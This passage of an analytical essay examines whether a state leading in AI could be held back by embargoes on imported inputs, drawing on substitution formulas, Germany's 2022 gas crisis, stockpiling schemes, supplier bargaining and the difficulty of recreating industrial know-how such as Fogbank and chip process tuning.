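That reply works against the forecast, but it is less useful against an embargo. The critic still expects limits after 2030, such as energy. A foreign machine that nobody at home can build would be another limit, and its scarcity would have nothing to do with labour. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) lists the chipmaking machines of the Dutch firm ASML as an example of a weak link, alongside the O-ring and the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The weak-link logic can still hold for such a machine even if the growth forecast is wrong about robots.

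### People and organizations

Some weak links are institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks.

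This kind of delay could come at several points in a programme to replace an import. A ministry has to choose a supplier, engineers have to trust a process that an AI system designed, and an aircraft maker has to approve the new part before it flies. Making the design work ten times faster would not by itself speed up any of these steps tenfold. Self-driving cars show how long such steps can take in peacetime. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for them.

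Binder discounts slow adoption for two reasons. He thinks AI workers would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, since a firm can give them work without reorganising itself around them. He also considers a few years of slow adoption negligible, given that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The first argument is somewhat persuasive, especially for office work. But a few years matter here, because a foreign supplier's leverage may last no longer than that. If slow adoption stretches a three-year replacement to six years, an embargo can do harm for twice as long.

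Still, Kapoor and colleagues describe a whole society adapting to AI, mostly in ordinary conditions, so their argument is better evidence of slow growth across the economy than of slow replacement of one urgently needed material. A government that has lost an essential import can order a few dozen firms to change how they work, and those firms will have a strong reason to obey. The verification gap could support either a faster or a slower timeline. The yield of a production line is easy to measure, which suits AI, but each measurement requires a real batch.

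### An imported input in the same formula

The weak-link formula applies to an imported input almost unchanged. Let *s* be the input's share of costs before the cut and *x* the fraction of the old supply that remains. If the quantities of all other inputs stay the same, output as a fraction of its former level is

[(1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

If the supply of an input worth 2 percent of costs falls by 90 percent, *x* is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and output falls to 1/(0.98 + 0.02/0.1), or about 85 percent of its former level. At an elasticity of 0.2, the inner exponent is −4, so 0.1 becomes 0.1^(−4), or 10,000, and output falls to 27 percent of its former level.

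| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 30 percent cut | After a 50 percent cut | After a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 percent | 98 percent | 85 percent |
| 0.2 | 98 percent | 94 percent | 27 percent |
| 0.05 | 86 percent | 61 percent | 12 percent |

So when the elasticity is low, a deep cut in an input's supply can sharply reduce output even if the input is a tiny share of costs. At an elasticity of 0.05, output falls almost as far as the supply of the input. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the equivalent result for growth. If strongly complementary inputs grow at different rates, output ends up growing only as fast as the slowest of them. If an economy's robots doubled every year but its supply of an essential part grew by 3 percent a year, its output would eventually grow by only 3 percent a year.

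The first small plants would undo most of the damage, long before home production met the whole need. In the table, at an elasticity of 0.2, bringing supply back from a tenth of its old level to half raises output from 27 to 94 percent of its previous level. The reward for building those plants would also be very large, because after the 90 percent cut, the scarce input's share of costs in a competitive market would rise from 2 percent to more than 99.

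The result also depends on whether the formula describes one industry's output or the whole economy's. Suppose the missing material goes into aircraft engines, and engine production falls to 27 percent of its previous level. If engines account for 2 percent of the economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution between engines and other inputs is 0.5, the economy's output falls by only about 5 percent. The loss is smaller because airlines can fly old engines for longer and passengers can take trains, though an air force may have no such alternative.

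### How elasticities change with time

In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti cite surveys and recent studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at roughly 0.4 to 0.7. That range describes machines and workers in general, and the elasticity can be much lower for a particular imported part over a few months.

The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan provided an unusually clean test of how easily factories can replace foreign parts. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) examined Japanese-owned plants in the United States that relied on parts from Japan. In the following months, the plants' output fell roughly one for one with their imports, as would be expected if they could hardly substitute other parts. But the disruption was short, and managers who expect deliveries to resume have little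 reason to redesign a product.

Buyers have more options over several years. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) finds that when a tariff raised the price of a product by 1 percent, imports from the affected countries fell by about 0.76 percent within a year and by about 2 percent in the long run, which took seven to ten years to reach. This measure differs from σ because it includes switching to other foreign sellers, but it is some of the best evidence that buyers need most of a decade to adjust fully. It probably overstates the delay after an embargo, because a small tariff creates much less urgency than a loss of supply.

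Buyers adapt more over time because they can redesign products, approve new suppliers and replace equipment that only works with the old input. AI could speed up the redesign considerably. The elasticity might still be close to zero in the first month but reach its higher long-run value in three years instead of ten.

### Germany without Russian gas

The best natural test of these ideas came in 2022, when Germany lost its Russian gas supply. Russia had provided about 55 percent of German gas imports in 2021. German factories used gas for heat and as a raw material for chemicals, and about half of German homes heated with it.

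*What If?*, a March 2022 paper by Bachmann, Baqaee, Bayer and colleagues, estimated that suddenly losing Russian energy would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of its GDP, assuming that gas supply fell by about 30 percent. The formula gives a similar answer. If gas accounts for 1.2 percent of the economy's costs and the elasticity is only 0.1, a 30 percent cut in gas reduces output by a little under 3 percent. With no substitution at all, output would fall by 30 percent.

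Many people in industry and government thought the forecast reckless. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and the economist Tom Krebs estimated that the loss could reach 12 percent of GDP. Critics pointed out that a glass furnace can run only on its usual fuel, and that a shortage of basic chemicals would spread to the businesses that buy them.

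Russia reduced gas deliveries in June and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports the outcome, though Moll and Schularick were judging a forecast they had worked on. Germany cut its gas use by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. The economy had a mild recession over the winter. Output of energy-intensive products fell sharply, but industrial production as a whole held up fairly well, partly because firms imported gas-intensive chemicals such as ammonia instead of making them.

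If Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas and Germany learned to use 20 percent less, lower consumption covered only about a third of the loss, and other supplies covered the rest. Most of the replacement gas came through existing pipelines from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, and some of that had reached Dutch and Belgian ports as liquefied gas. Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas until December 2022, when one opened at Wilhelmshaven after about 200 days of work. Building the new terminals was an impressive feat, but they contributed very little to getting Germany through the first winter, and even in 2023 they handled only about 7 percent of the country's gas imports.

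The outcome counts against the most pessimistic version of the slow view. People who knew the factories well greatly underestimated how far the whole economy could adapt, and they may be making the same mistake about other inputs. But Germany adapted without replacing Russian gas with its own. It used less, bought from other countries and imported some of the products it had stopped making. All three depended on foreign sellers who were willing to trade.

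Gas is also easier to replace than a specialized machine. Norwegian gas burns like Russian gas, and a firm can use 20 percent less of it. But a lithography machine missing 20 percent of its parts can't print chips, and if only one company makes the machine, buyers have no other supplier. A machine embargo does take longer to reduce current production, because gas is used up when it burns, while a machine already on the factory floor keeps working for years if the owner can get spare parts. The embargo stops expansion first, which could severely limit a country that hopes to double its industry every year.

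### Closure in self-replicating factories

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to design factories that could copy themselves in space. They use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make. A system with full closure needs only energy and raw materials from outside.

A 1980 NASA summer study, later published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a factory for the Moon. A seed of about 100 tons would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in a year. The team thought the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass. The rest would be "vitamin" parts, such as microchips and precision bearings, which are light but so hard to make that shipping them from Earth would be cheaper.

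If closure is *c* and *m* tons of imported parts arrive each year, the system can add at most *m*/(1 − *c*) tons of new machinery a year. At 96 percent closure, each imported ton supports 25 tons of machinery. But the need for imports grows along with the system. The first copy of the lunar factory needs four tons of imported parts, and in the tenth year the colony needs about 2,000. One factory becomes 1,024 in ten years if deliveries are unlimited, but only 11 if they stay at four tons a year. Fixed deliveries make growth linear instead of exponential, even though the factories still make 96 percent of everything they use.

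A leading state could try to stockpile the vitamins, since they are small, but growth would quickly use up the stock. If use doubled every year, a ten-year supply at the current rate of use would run out in about three years.

Space engineers have proposed raising closure step by step. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello, Mueller and colleagues (2013) start with simple machines that can't copy themselves. Each generation makes more of the next one's parts, and advanced electronics come late. In their model, landing 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years is enough to reach full closure. A small stream of imports can therefore support an industry while it develops replacements for them. On Earth, that gives a leading state a reason to start early, while other countries are still willing to sell it the inputs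 it needs.

Mass is a poor measure of closure for a country under embargo. It suits space engineers because launch costs depend on mass. But a national industry could make 99.9 percent of its inputs by mass and still stall because it lacked chips.

### When the missing thing is a machine

Binder's reply to the weak-links argument is that freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, and the formula of Jones and Tonetti supports this. At an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, making 95 percent of tasks infinitely productive raises output only 3.6-fold if the 95 percent of workers this frees stay idle. If all of them can move to the remaining tasks, output rises by another factor of twenty, to about 72 times its old level. Binder's own figure of twentyfold growth assumes no substitution between tasks, so it is a cautious estimate of how far output could rise once workers move.

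Workers freed by automation can't replace a missing lithography machine, but they can get more output from existing machines. Running a machine around the clock instead of 12 hours a day doubles its output, though chip plants already run day and night and would gain little. Workers and robots can also operate older equipment that needs more steps, time and materials to make the same product. For some goods that may be enough, in which case the elasticity of substitution is higher than it first appeared.

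Freed workers and AI researchers can also try to recreate the machine. Binder expects that by the time production had grown twentyfold, someone would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks. Researchers might also find a way to replace imports, but losing a machine to an embargo can hold back the industry that would have paid for the research, whereas the economy can keep growing while a few tasks still need people. Adding researchers also has limits. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites estimates that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. That probably overstates the difficulty here, because the estimates concern new ideas, and an importer already knows that the machine is possible and often owns one to study. More teams would find a working design sooner, though each would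 still have to build a part before testing it.

### How delays could add up to a decade

A missing machine may contain parts that the country also imports, and making those parts may require further machines. Suppose a plant takes two years to build and tune, its main machine takes four years to recreate, and a special component of that machine takes another four. If each step has to wait for the one before, replacement takes ten years. The state could instead start on all three at once. If only the last year of work on the machine requires the finished component, and only the last year of work on the plant requires the finished machine, replacement takes six years. If AI halves the time for every step, these totals fall to five and three years.

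A decade is therefore plausible only if the chain is long and its steps can't overlap much, or if it contains a step that AI barely speeds up. The number of chains matters too. Suppose a product needs twenty foreign inputs, and the state has a 90 percent chance of replacing each within three years. If the chances are independent, it has only a 12 percent chance of replacing all twenty in that time. The chances wouldn't be independent, because AI good enough to solve one problem would probably solve many of the others. But the average replacement time would still be a bad guide, since production has to wait for the slowest input.

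The case for a decade or more is strongest for Chinese chipmaking, because the governments that control the sale of lithography machines and their key parts are mostly American allies. It is much weaker for American magnets, because factories can ration materials and allies could sell the United States some of what China withheld, much as Norway did for Germany.

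## The view that a leader need replace only part of what it imports

Germany got through the winter of 2022 without producing a substitute for Russian gas, because it only had to keep its economy running until other supplies arrived. The third view of replacement applies the same reasoning to a state that leads in AI. Foreign governments lose their leverage over such a state once it can outlast a cut-off in imports, and it could reach that point while still importing thousands of products.

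Many imports have so many sellers that no government can cut off the supply, and losing others would do little harm. Home production is urgent only when an input has few sellers, its loss would do serious harm, and replacing it would take longer than the state could manage without it. How long the state could manage depends on its stocks, rationing, and what friendly countries will sell.

Suppose a state has a stock of some metal equal to 12 months of normal use. Essential factories account for 60 percent of that use, and allies can supply 30 percent. If the main supplier stops selling, the stock has to provide only the remaining 30 percent that essential factories need, so it lasts 12/0.3, or 40 months. That is long enough to cover a replacement effort that takes three years.

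Fast growth would invalidate this calculation. If essential use doubled every year while allied deliveries stayed the same, the stock would last only about 17 months. An industrial explosion would help a leader build replacement plants, but it would also deplete the stocks meant to last until those plants open.

### The cost of breaking off trade

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative, examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He considers a break with foreign suppliers as part of that question.

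He starts from the idea that larger economies would grow faster after full automation, because output could pay for more robots and AI workers. In his simplified model, an economy's output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose the leader produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and *k* is 0.001. The leader initially grows at 6 percent a year and the rest of the world at 4 percent. The leader's share of world output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after 10 years and 86 percent after 15.

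In this model, countries that trade with one another grow as a unit, so the leader needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that share above half, citing the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the industrial revolution. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 percent. The share itself can't rise eightfold from a quarter.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

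Davidson raises the objection that no country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An American economy that began with more than half of world output would keep that share, and could still outgrow the others.

The threefold loss is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output loses two-thirds of its own output, it keeps its majority only if output elsewhere falls by more than half. The other countries could still trade with one another, so they might well lose less than the leader.

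The time needed to recover from a break in trade also depends on how fast the economy is growing. Recovering from a threefold loss takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. That is 1.6 years if output doubles every year, but over six years if it doubles every four. Recovery would therefore take much longer if the break came early in the transition, when growth is still slow. If total output followed the path Binder calculates for energy, with a first doubling in 4.3 years and a second in 2.3, recovery would take about 5.6 years. That estimate is optimistic, because Binder's path assumes that existing trade continues, and an economy that has just lost its supply of chips or machine parts may not grow at its old pace.

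Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one. The leader would replace one import after another, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. If output doubled every year with full trade and every 15 months during a gradual separation, after three years it would be 8 times its starting level with trade and about 5.3 times without. If a sudden separation first cut output to a third, it would reach only about 2.7 times its starting level in that time, even if it then doubled every year. The leader might also avoid most of the lost output by negotiating, since other countries would know that it could survive a break.

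A leader can separate gradually only if its suppliers keep selling to it while it becomes independent of them. Davidson's essay deals mainly with a leader that chooses to stop trading. In an embargo, by contrast, the suppliers choose the timing, and they would prefer to stop selling when it would hurt the leader most.

### The debate with Kokotajlo

In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, defended a stronger claim. He thought it obvious that the United States could outgrow the world in the case Davidson described, and argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do so with a six-month lead. He assumed that AI would then be improving itself very rapidly, as in his scenario, and that there would be no war or trade embargo.

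Davidson had called the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his own thesis, because countries that lag behind can copy what the leader had to invent. In his main argument, Kokotajlo replied that engineers abroad would still need months or years to take a new product apart and reproduce it. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. Davidson answered that the engineers would also have AI, bought from the leader or a competitor, and that it should speed up copying about as much as invention. By the end they agreed that their disagreement depended largely on whether other countries would get similarly capable AI in time.

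They also disagreed about ASML. Davidson expected a leading AI company to do better by working with ASML than by trying to overtake it, and thought ASML could bargain hard because it could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought superhuman AI would find a way around an uncooperative supplier. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its staff, or pay its suppliers to deliver elsewhere and build the machines in under six months. Davidson doubted this because much of the data sits on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads, and ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. He expected a delay of many months even for a very capable newcomer.

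Even if Kokotajlo is right, a leading state could still be vulnerable to an embargo. In his example, Israel would sell software, drugs and films to the world and spend the income on minerals and other materials, so it would depend on imports during the months when it was pulling ahead. He added that an embargo might fail, depending on how large an industrial base an advanced robot economy needs to get started, but nobody in the exchange estimated that size. Davidson, in turn, conceded that if the leader could stop everyone else from developing comparable AI for years, perhaps by sabotage, ASML could no longer wait for a better customer.

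### What a state can store

A stockpile gives a state time without requiring any new technology. If use doubles every *d* years, a stock worth *S* years of present use lasts

*d* × log₂(1 + *S* × ln 2/*d*) years

With a stock worth 24 months of present use and a doubling time of one year, this comes to about 15 months.

| Stock, in months of present use | Lasts if use doubles every four years | Lasts if use doubles every year | Lasts if use doubles every six months |
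|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 24 | 21 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 60 | 43 months | 26 months | 18 months |

The state could instead keep its use of the input constant, and the stock would last its full term. But the state would have to give up growth in everything that needs the input.

Most metals keep well, but some materials are harder to store. Lithium hydroxide, used in batteries, degrades within about six months, and gallium, which chipmakers need, melts at around 30°C, according to Logistics Manager's *IEA examines warehousing needs for stockpiling critical minerals*. Warehouse operators can normally sell old material and buy fresh. Once an embargo stops deliveries, however, a stockpile of material that keeps for six months can last at most about that long, however large it is. Ore keeps longer, but the state needs a refinery to make use of it.

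A state that fears a chip embargo would usually do better to buy chips early and install them at once than to stockpile them, because chips can be stored for years but do no computing in the meantime. Once the embargo began, its data centres would keep running, and it would lose only the ability to expand them and replace failed chips. Spare parts for factory machines are worth storing, provided engineers can predict which ones will break.

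Servicing is harder, because it depends on people who know the machine, and their employer can call them home. ASML's machines are especially demanding to maintain. Storage also protects present production much better than it protects a country's place at the technological frontier, because a country can't store tools that don't exist yet. If the best foreign chips doubled in performance every two years, a country limited to its old machines would be making chips with a quarter of the performance after four years, even if every machine still worked perfectly.

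### Current stockpiles and allied suppliers

The largest new American scheme is Project Vault, a minerals reserve funded by a $10 billion loan from the US Export-Import Bank and $2 billion of private capital. Manufacturers pay a fee for the right to draw on the reserve, and commodity traders buy and store the material. Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, reports that the traders Glencore and Mercuria are committing $1 billion. According to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the chairman of the company that runs the reserve expected in October to lend several hundred million dollars, possibly $1 billion, to a first group of more than ten manufacturers.

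The reserve's $12 billion budget would go much further for some minerals than for others. *Project Vault*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, cites an estimate that a 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion. At that price, the whole budget would buy less than five months' supply of a metal that many countries sell anyway. The yttrium that China sold the United States in the eight months before its 2025 restrictions, however, would fit into a couple of dozen shipping containers. Limiting the reserve to military needs would save even more, since the center's *Five Key Decisions to Revitalize US Critical Mineral Stockpiles* finds that a stockpile large enough to influence markets may cost over six times as much as one for defence.

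Finding a seller is the harder problem. The Center on Global Energy Policy points out that for several key minerals, the United States can fill a reserve this year only by buying from China, the country whose restrictions it fears. China could respond by licensing only what American factories use each month, leaving nothing to store. The reserve also faces a legal deadline, because the Export-Import Bank's authorization expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

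Stockpiling by one country can hurt others. American defence firms have warned that the US reserve could raise the prices of scarce materials (MiningMX, *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn*, 2026). The research centre CETEx argues that when several large economies build reserves at once in tight markets, they may cause the shortages they fear. France announced its own reserve in November 2026, in the same week that a plan for a joint European one stalled (Castellet Nogués, *L'Affaire Stockpile*, 2026). A shared reserve would avoid some of this competition. *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (2025), a Hoover Institution working paper, proposes an allied reserve of at least 12 months' peacetime demand, and Baskaran, in *Project Vault*, describes the American scheme as one that allies could join later.

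China is also building reserves. In June 2026 its planning and energy agencies called for strategic mineral reserves of moderate scale, with a schedule for what to store and when, according to 每日经济新闻's *两部门：加强新能源关键矿产资源供给* (2026). China dominates the refining of many metals but buys much of the ore abroad. Yicai Global's *How China Can Strengthen Resilience of Its Critical Minerals Supply Chains* describes a supply network that includes African copper and cobalt, South-East Asian nickel and South American lithium. A new state-backed investment company is meant to strengthen China's position in overseas mines, according to Mining Weekly's *China expands strategic mineral toolkit with new investment firm* (2026). These measures address China's dependence on foreign ore but not its need for advanced lithography machines, for which it has no friendly supplier.

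The United States has friendly suppliers and has begun to organize them. Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Its founding declaration dates from December 2025, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and the European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). In November, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration and agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). An article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

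Allied supply can remove most of a rival's leverage even if it replaces only part of the lost deliveries, just as the first small home plants would undo most of the damage from a deep cut. But the ally keeps its own leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, although both were American allies. An ally is much less likely to impose a full embargo, but it can still use its position to bargain over tariffs, technology or defence. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea and Britain among November's signatories, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, where the two companies that are hardest to replace are based. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks that Europe's lack of a common chip policy currently weakens its bargaining power, despite ASML.

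### What suppliers can do before they lose their hold

Suppliers can see replacement coming, and the political scientist Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a theory of how they might react. Scholars had long disagreed about whether trade makes war less likely, because it gives states something to lose, or more likely, because it makes them vulnerable. Copeland argues that the answer depends more on the trade a dependent state expects in the future than on how much it trades today. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may go to war while it is still strong, as Japan did in 1941 after losing access to American oil.

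In simplified form, let *p* be the chance that trade continues, *B* the benefit if it does and *C* the cost if it stops. The expected value of relying on trade is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 20, the value is 7 when *p* is 0.9 and −5 when *p* is 0.5. Today's trade volume could be the same in both cases. Historians can rarely measure *p*, and it is easy to infer a leader's pessimism from the war that followed, so the theory is better at explaining why a leader chose war than at predicting when a war will start.

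Copeland's argument applies to both sides. The leader depends on foreign inputs, and if it expects an embargo, it will stockpile and replace them sooner. Suppliers depend on the leader's purchases, and probably on its AI. Once suppliers expect the leader to stop buying, their current sales give them less reason for restraint.

In the earlier example, the leader has a one-year stock and a three-year replacement programme. If the supplier stops selling on the first day, the leader faces two years of shortage and the supplier gives up three years of sales. If the supplier waits a year, it can cause only one year of shortage and gives up two years of sales. After two years, a cut-off would cause no shortage. A supplier that intends to use its leverage should therefore use it early, perhaps before the leader has filled its stockpile.

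Before the programme starts, the supplier has more reason to keep selling, because it might sell to the leader for decades and an embargo would push the leader to replace it. China's restrictions have already had some of this effect. In July 2026 it barred its exporters from supplying certain materials to 14 European companies, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, and Castellet Nogués counts such pressure among the reasons for the French reserve. A supplier's government and its firms may also disagree about an embargo, which gives the government leverage but costs the firms revenue. If several countries supply the leader, each would prefer that another stop selling and bear the loss.

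Short of an embargo, a supplier can raise its price to earn as much as possible before the leader's own plants open. It can also sell so cheaply that those plants never make a profit, much as cheap Chinese production helped to ruin the American rare earth mine at Mountain Pass. A government can protect its new plants with subsidies or, as in the French scheme, price guarantees. Low prices would then mostly give the leader cheap material to stockpile.

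Suppliers could also become less dependent on the leader by copying its technology. Davidson thinks they would have plenty of opportunity, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and American AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad. For example, an American AI might direct workers in a German factory as they built new kinds of robots, which would leave the robots and much of the experience in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and risk losing customers to Chinese AI companies.

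Bargaining may suit both sides better. A firm like ASML could ask for access to the leader's best AI, a share of the profits from improved machines, or a long contract that continues after the leader can make its own machines. In Copeland's terms, such a contract raises the supplier's expectation of future trade and weakens its motive to cut off supply early. But the supplier has to trust the leader to keep buying once it no longer needs to. Owning part of the leader's new plants would be safer than relying on a promise, though the plants would be on the leader's territory, where its government could seize them.

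## Whether AI can recreate industrial know-how

A leading state depends on a foreign supplier at least until it learns how to make the product itself. In the worked timeline, research took 18 of the 60 months, and under the middle column's assumption, AI would make it ten times faster. People who expect replacement within a few years think automated research could recover in months what foreign firms learned over decades. Sceptics point to tacit knowledge, which an AI system can't read because nobody wrote it down.

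### Why complex products are hard to copy

An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing can often tell that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use this example to explain why states struggle to copy advanced weapons. They argue that such tacit knowledge matters more as products become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. When the number of parts rises a thousandfold, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other rises about a millionfold. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that cause trouble by building and testing prototypes. Most of what they learn stays with them and their firm.

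A state copying foreign technology also needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience that allow it to use foreign knowledge. The Soviet Union learned through a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. An AI-led programme with stolen files would have the same problem if it lacked the tools.

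Foreign technology used to be easier to copy. In the 1930s Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to being at the forefront of aviation in three years. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's quick imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 fighter, despite its extensive cyber espionage. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and in both the copier had to match the best weapon in the world. A replacement for an imported input often has to meet a lower standard. For example, a car can use a slightly weaker magnet if its designers make the motor a little bigger. Magnets and refined metals are therefore probably easier to replace than the argument implies, but it fits the most advanced chipmaking machines well.

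### Remaking Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme once had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The programme had made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, planned to make it again. By then almost all the experts had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

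The agency thought two years of trial production would be enough to perfect the process. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 but opened it about a year late. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and a crash effort called Code Blue failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due. The agency completed that warhead in September 2008. These problems and delays cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production. Most of the rest paid for work on a substitute material and for keeping the idle warhead assembly plant ready.

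The cause was a missing impurity that the warhead needed. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a TWZ article that draws on one from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant made a purer material than the old one had. The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered.

The Fogbank timeline suggests that recovering lost know-how is difficult but feasible. The first warhead was finished about two and a half years after the plant opened, compared with the two years the agency had planned. GAO observes that the plant's late start matches the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. The agency had also stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, and so lost a chance to learn earlier. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes a newspaper article that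 presented the delay as a sign of eroding expertise, and cites GAO's findings of poor management. The agency says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original.

AI might have shortened those two and a half years. By comparing old and new samples, a system could have identified the impurity as a possible cause within hours, though staff would still have had to make and test new batches to confirm it. Simulation might also have avoided the problem. In 2000 the agency considered a substitute that was easier to make, but it couldn't show conclusively with its computer models that the substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for the agency to start developing a substitute. A state replacing an import can also look for a different product that does the same job. But simulations can also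 be wrong. For another weapon, the B61 bomb, the agency assumed that modelling would be enough to get a component right and that a physical test would confirm it, but some of the tests failed.

### Tuning a chipmaking process

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, measured how well algorithms could do a task that depends heavily on experience. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, they built a game around plasma etching, in which charged gas cuts tiny holes into a silicon wafer. A player chooses a recipe of gas flows, pressure, power and temperature, and a simulator returns the shape of the hole. The player tries to reach a target shape at the lowest cost. Each recipe costs $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch for use of the machine, in line with real costs. A random recipe has a 0.003 percent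 chance of success.

Six process engineers with doctorates played. The best of them, who had more than seven years of experience, reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms then made 100 attempts each. They used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the results so far to choose the next test, and began with no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer.

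The best results came when the expert did the early exploration and narrowed the range of settings, and an algorithm then took over completely. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. An algorithm that took over too early wasted tests on hopeless recipes. The cost also rose if the expert continued too long, because the engineers were slow at the final adjustments, when every measurement has to be right at the same time. This suggests that a state replacing an import could already use early algorithms to help with fine-tuning during the ramp-up.

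Cost is also a questionable measure for a government in a hurry. Kanarik and colleagues stopped most unaided attempts at $105,000 but let one continue, which reached the target at $739,000. A chip takes hundreds of process steps, and nearly half use plasma. If there are 250 plasma steps, developing them all would cost about $26 million at the expert's price and $185 million at the unaided run's. The true cost would be higher because each step affects the ones after it, but either sum is small compared with the cost of an advanced chip plant. Time is the bigger problem. The algorithm tested one recipe at a time after its opening set, so the long run took at least 350 rounds. The engineers tested about four recipes at once, so the expert needed about 21 rounds. If each round took a day, the algorithm would need most of a year and the expert three weeks.

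The 2023 result is weak evidence of how well the best AI would do now. Those algorithms had no built-in knowledge of physics, while current language models have been trained on a large technical literature and could probably do some of the early exploration that only the expert could do then. They would still lack whatever the engineers had learned from their employer's own machines. The game also assumed that a working plasma etcher was available, and a foreign government might refuse to sell that kind of machine.

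### Robot laboratories

More tests could make up for less experience, and robots can run tests all night. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California opened the A-Lab in 2023 to make new solid materials. Its AI chooses a recipe, robots mix and bake the powders, and an X-ray instrument measures the product. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) says the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. The lab cost $2 million and could handle up to 200 samples a day, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. If the lab ran at full capacity for three years, the equipment would cost about $9 per sample, compared with over $1,000 for a test on a chip wafer.

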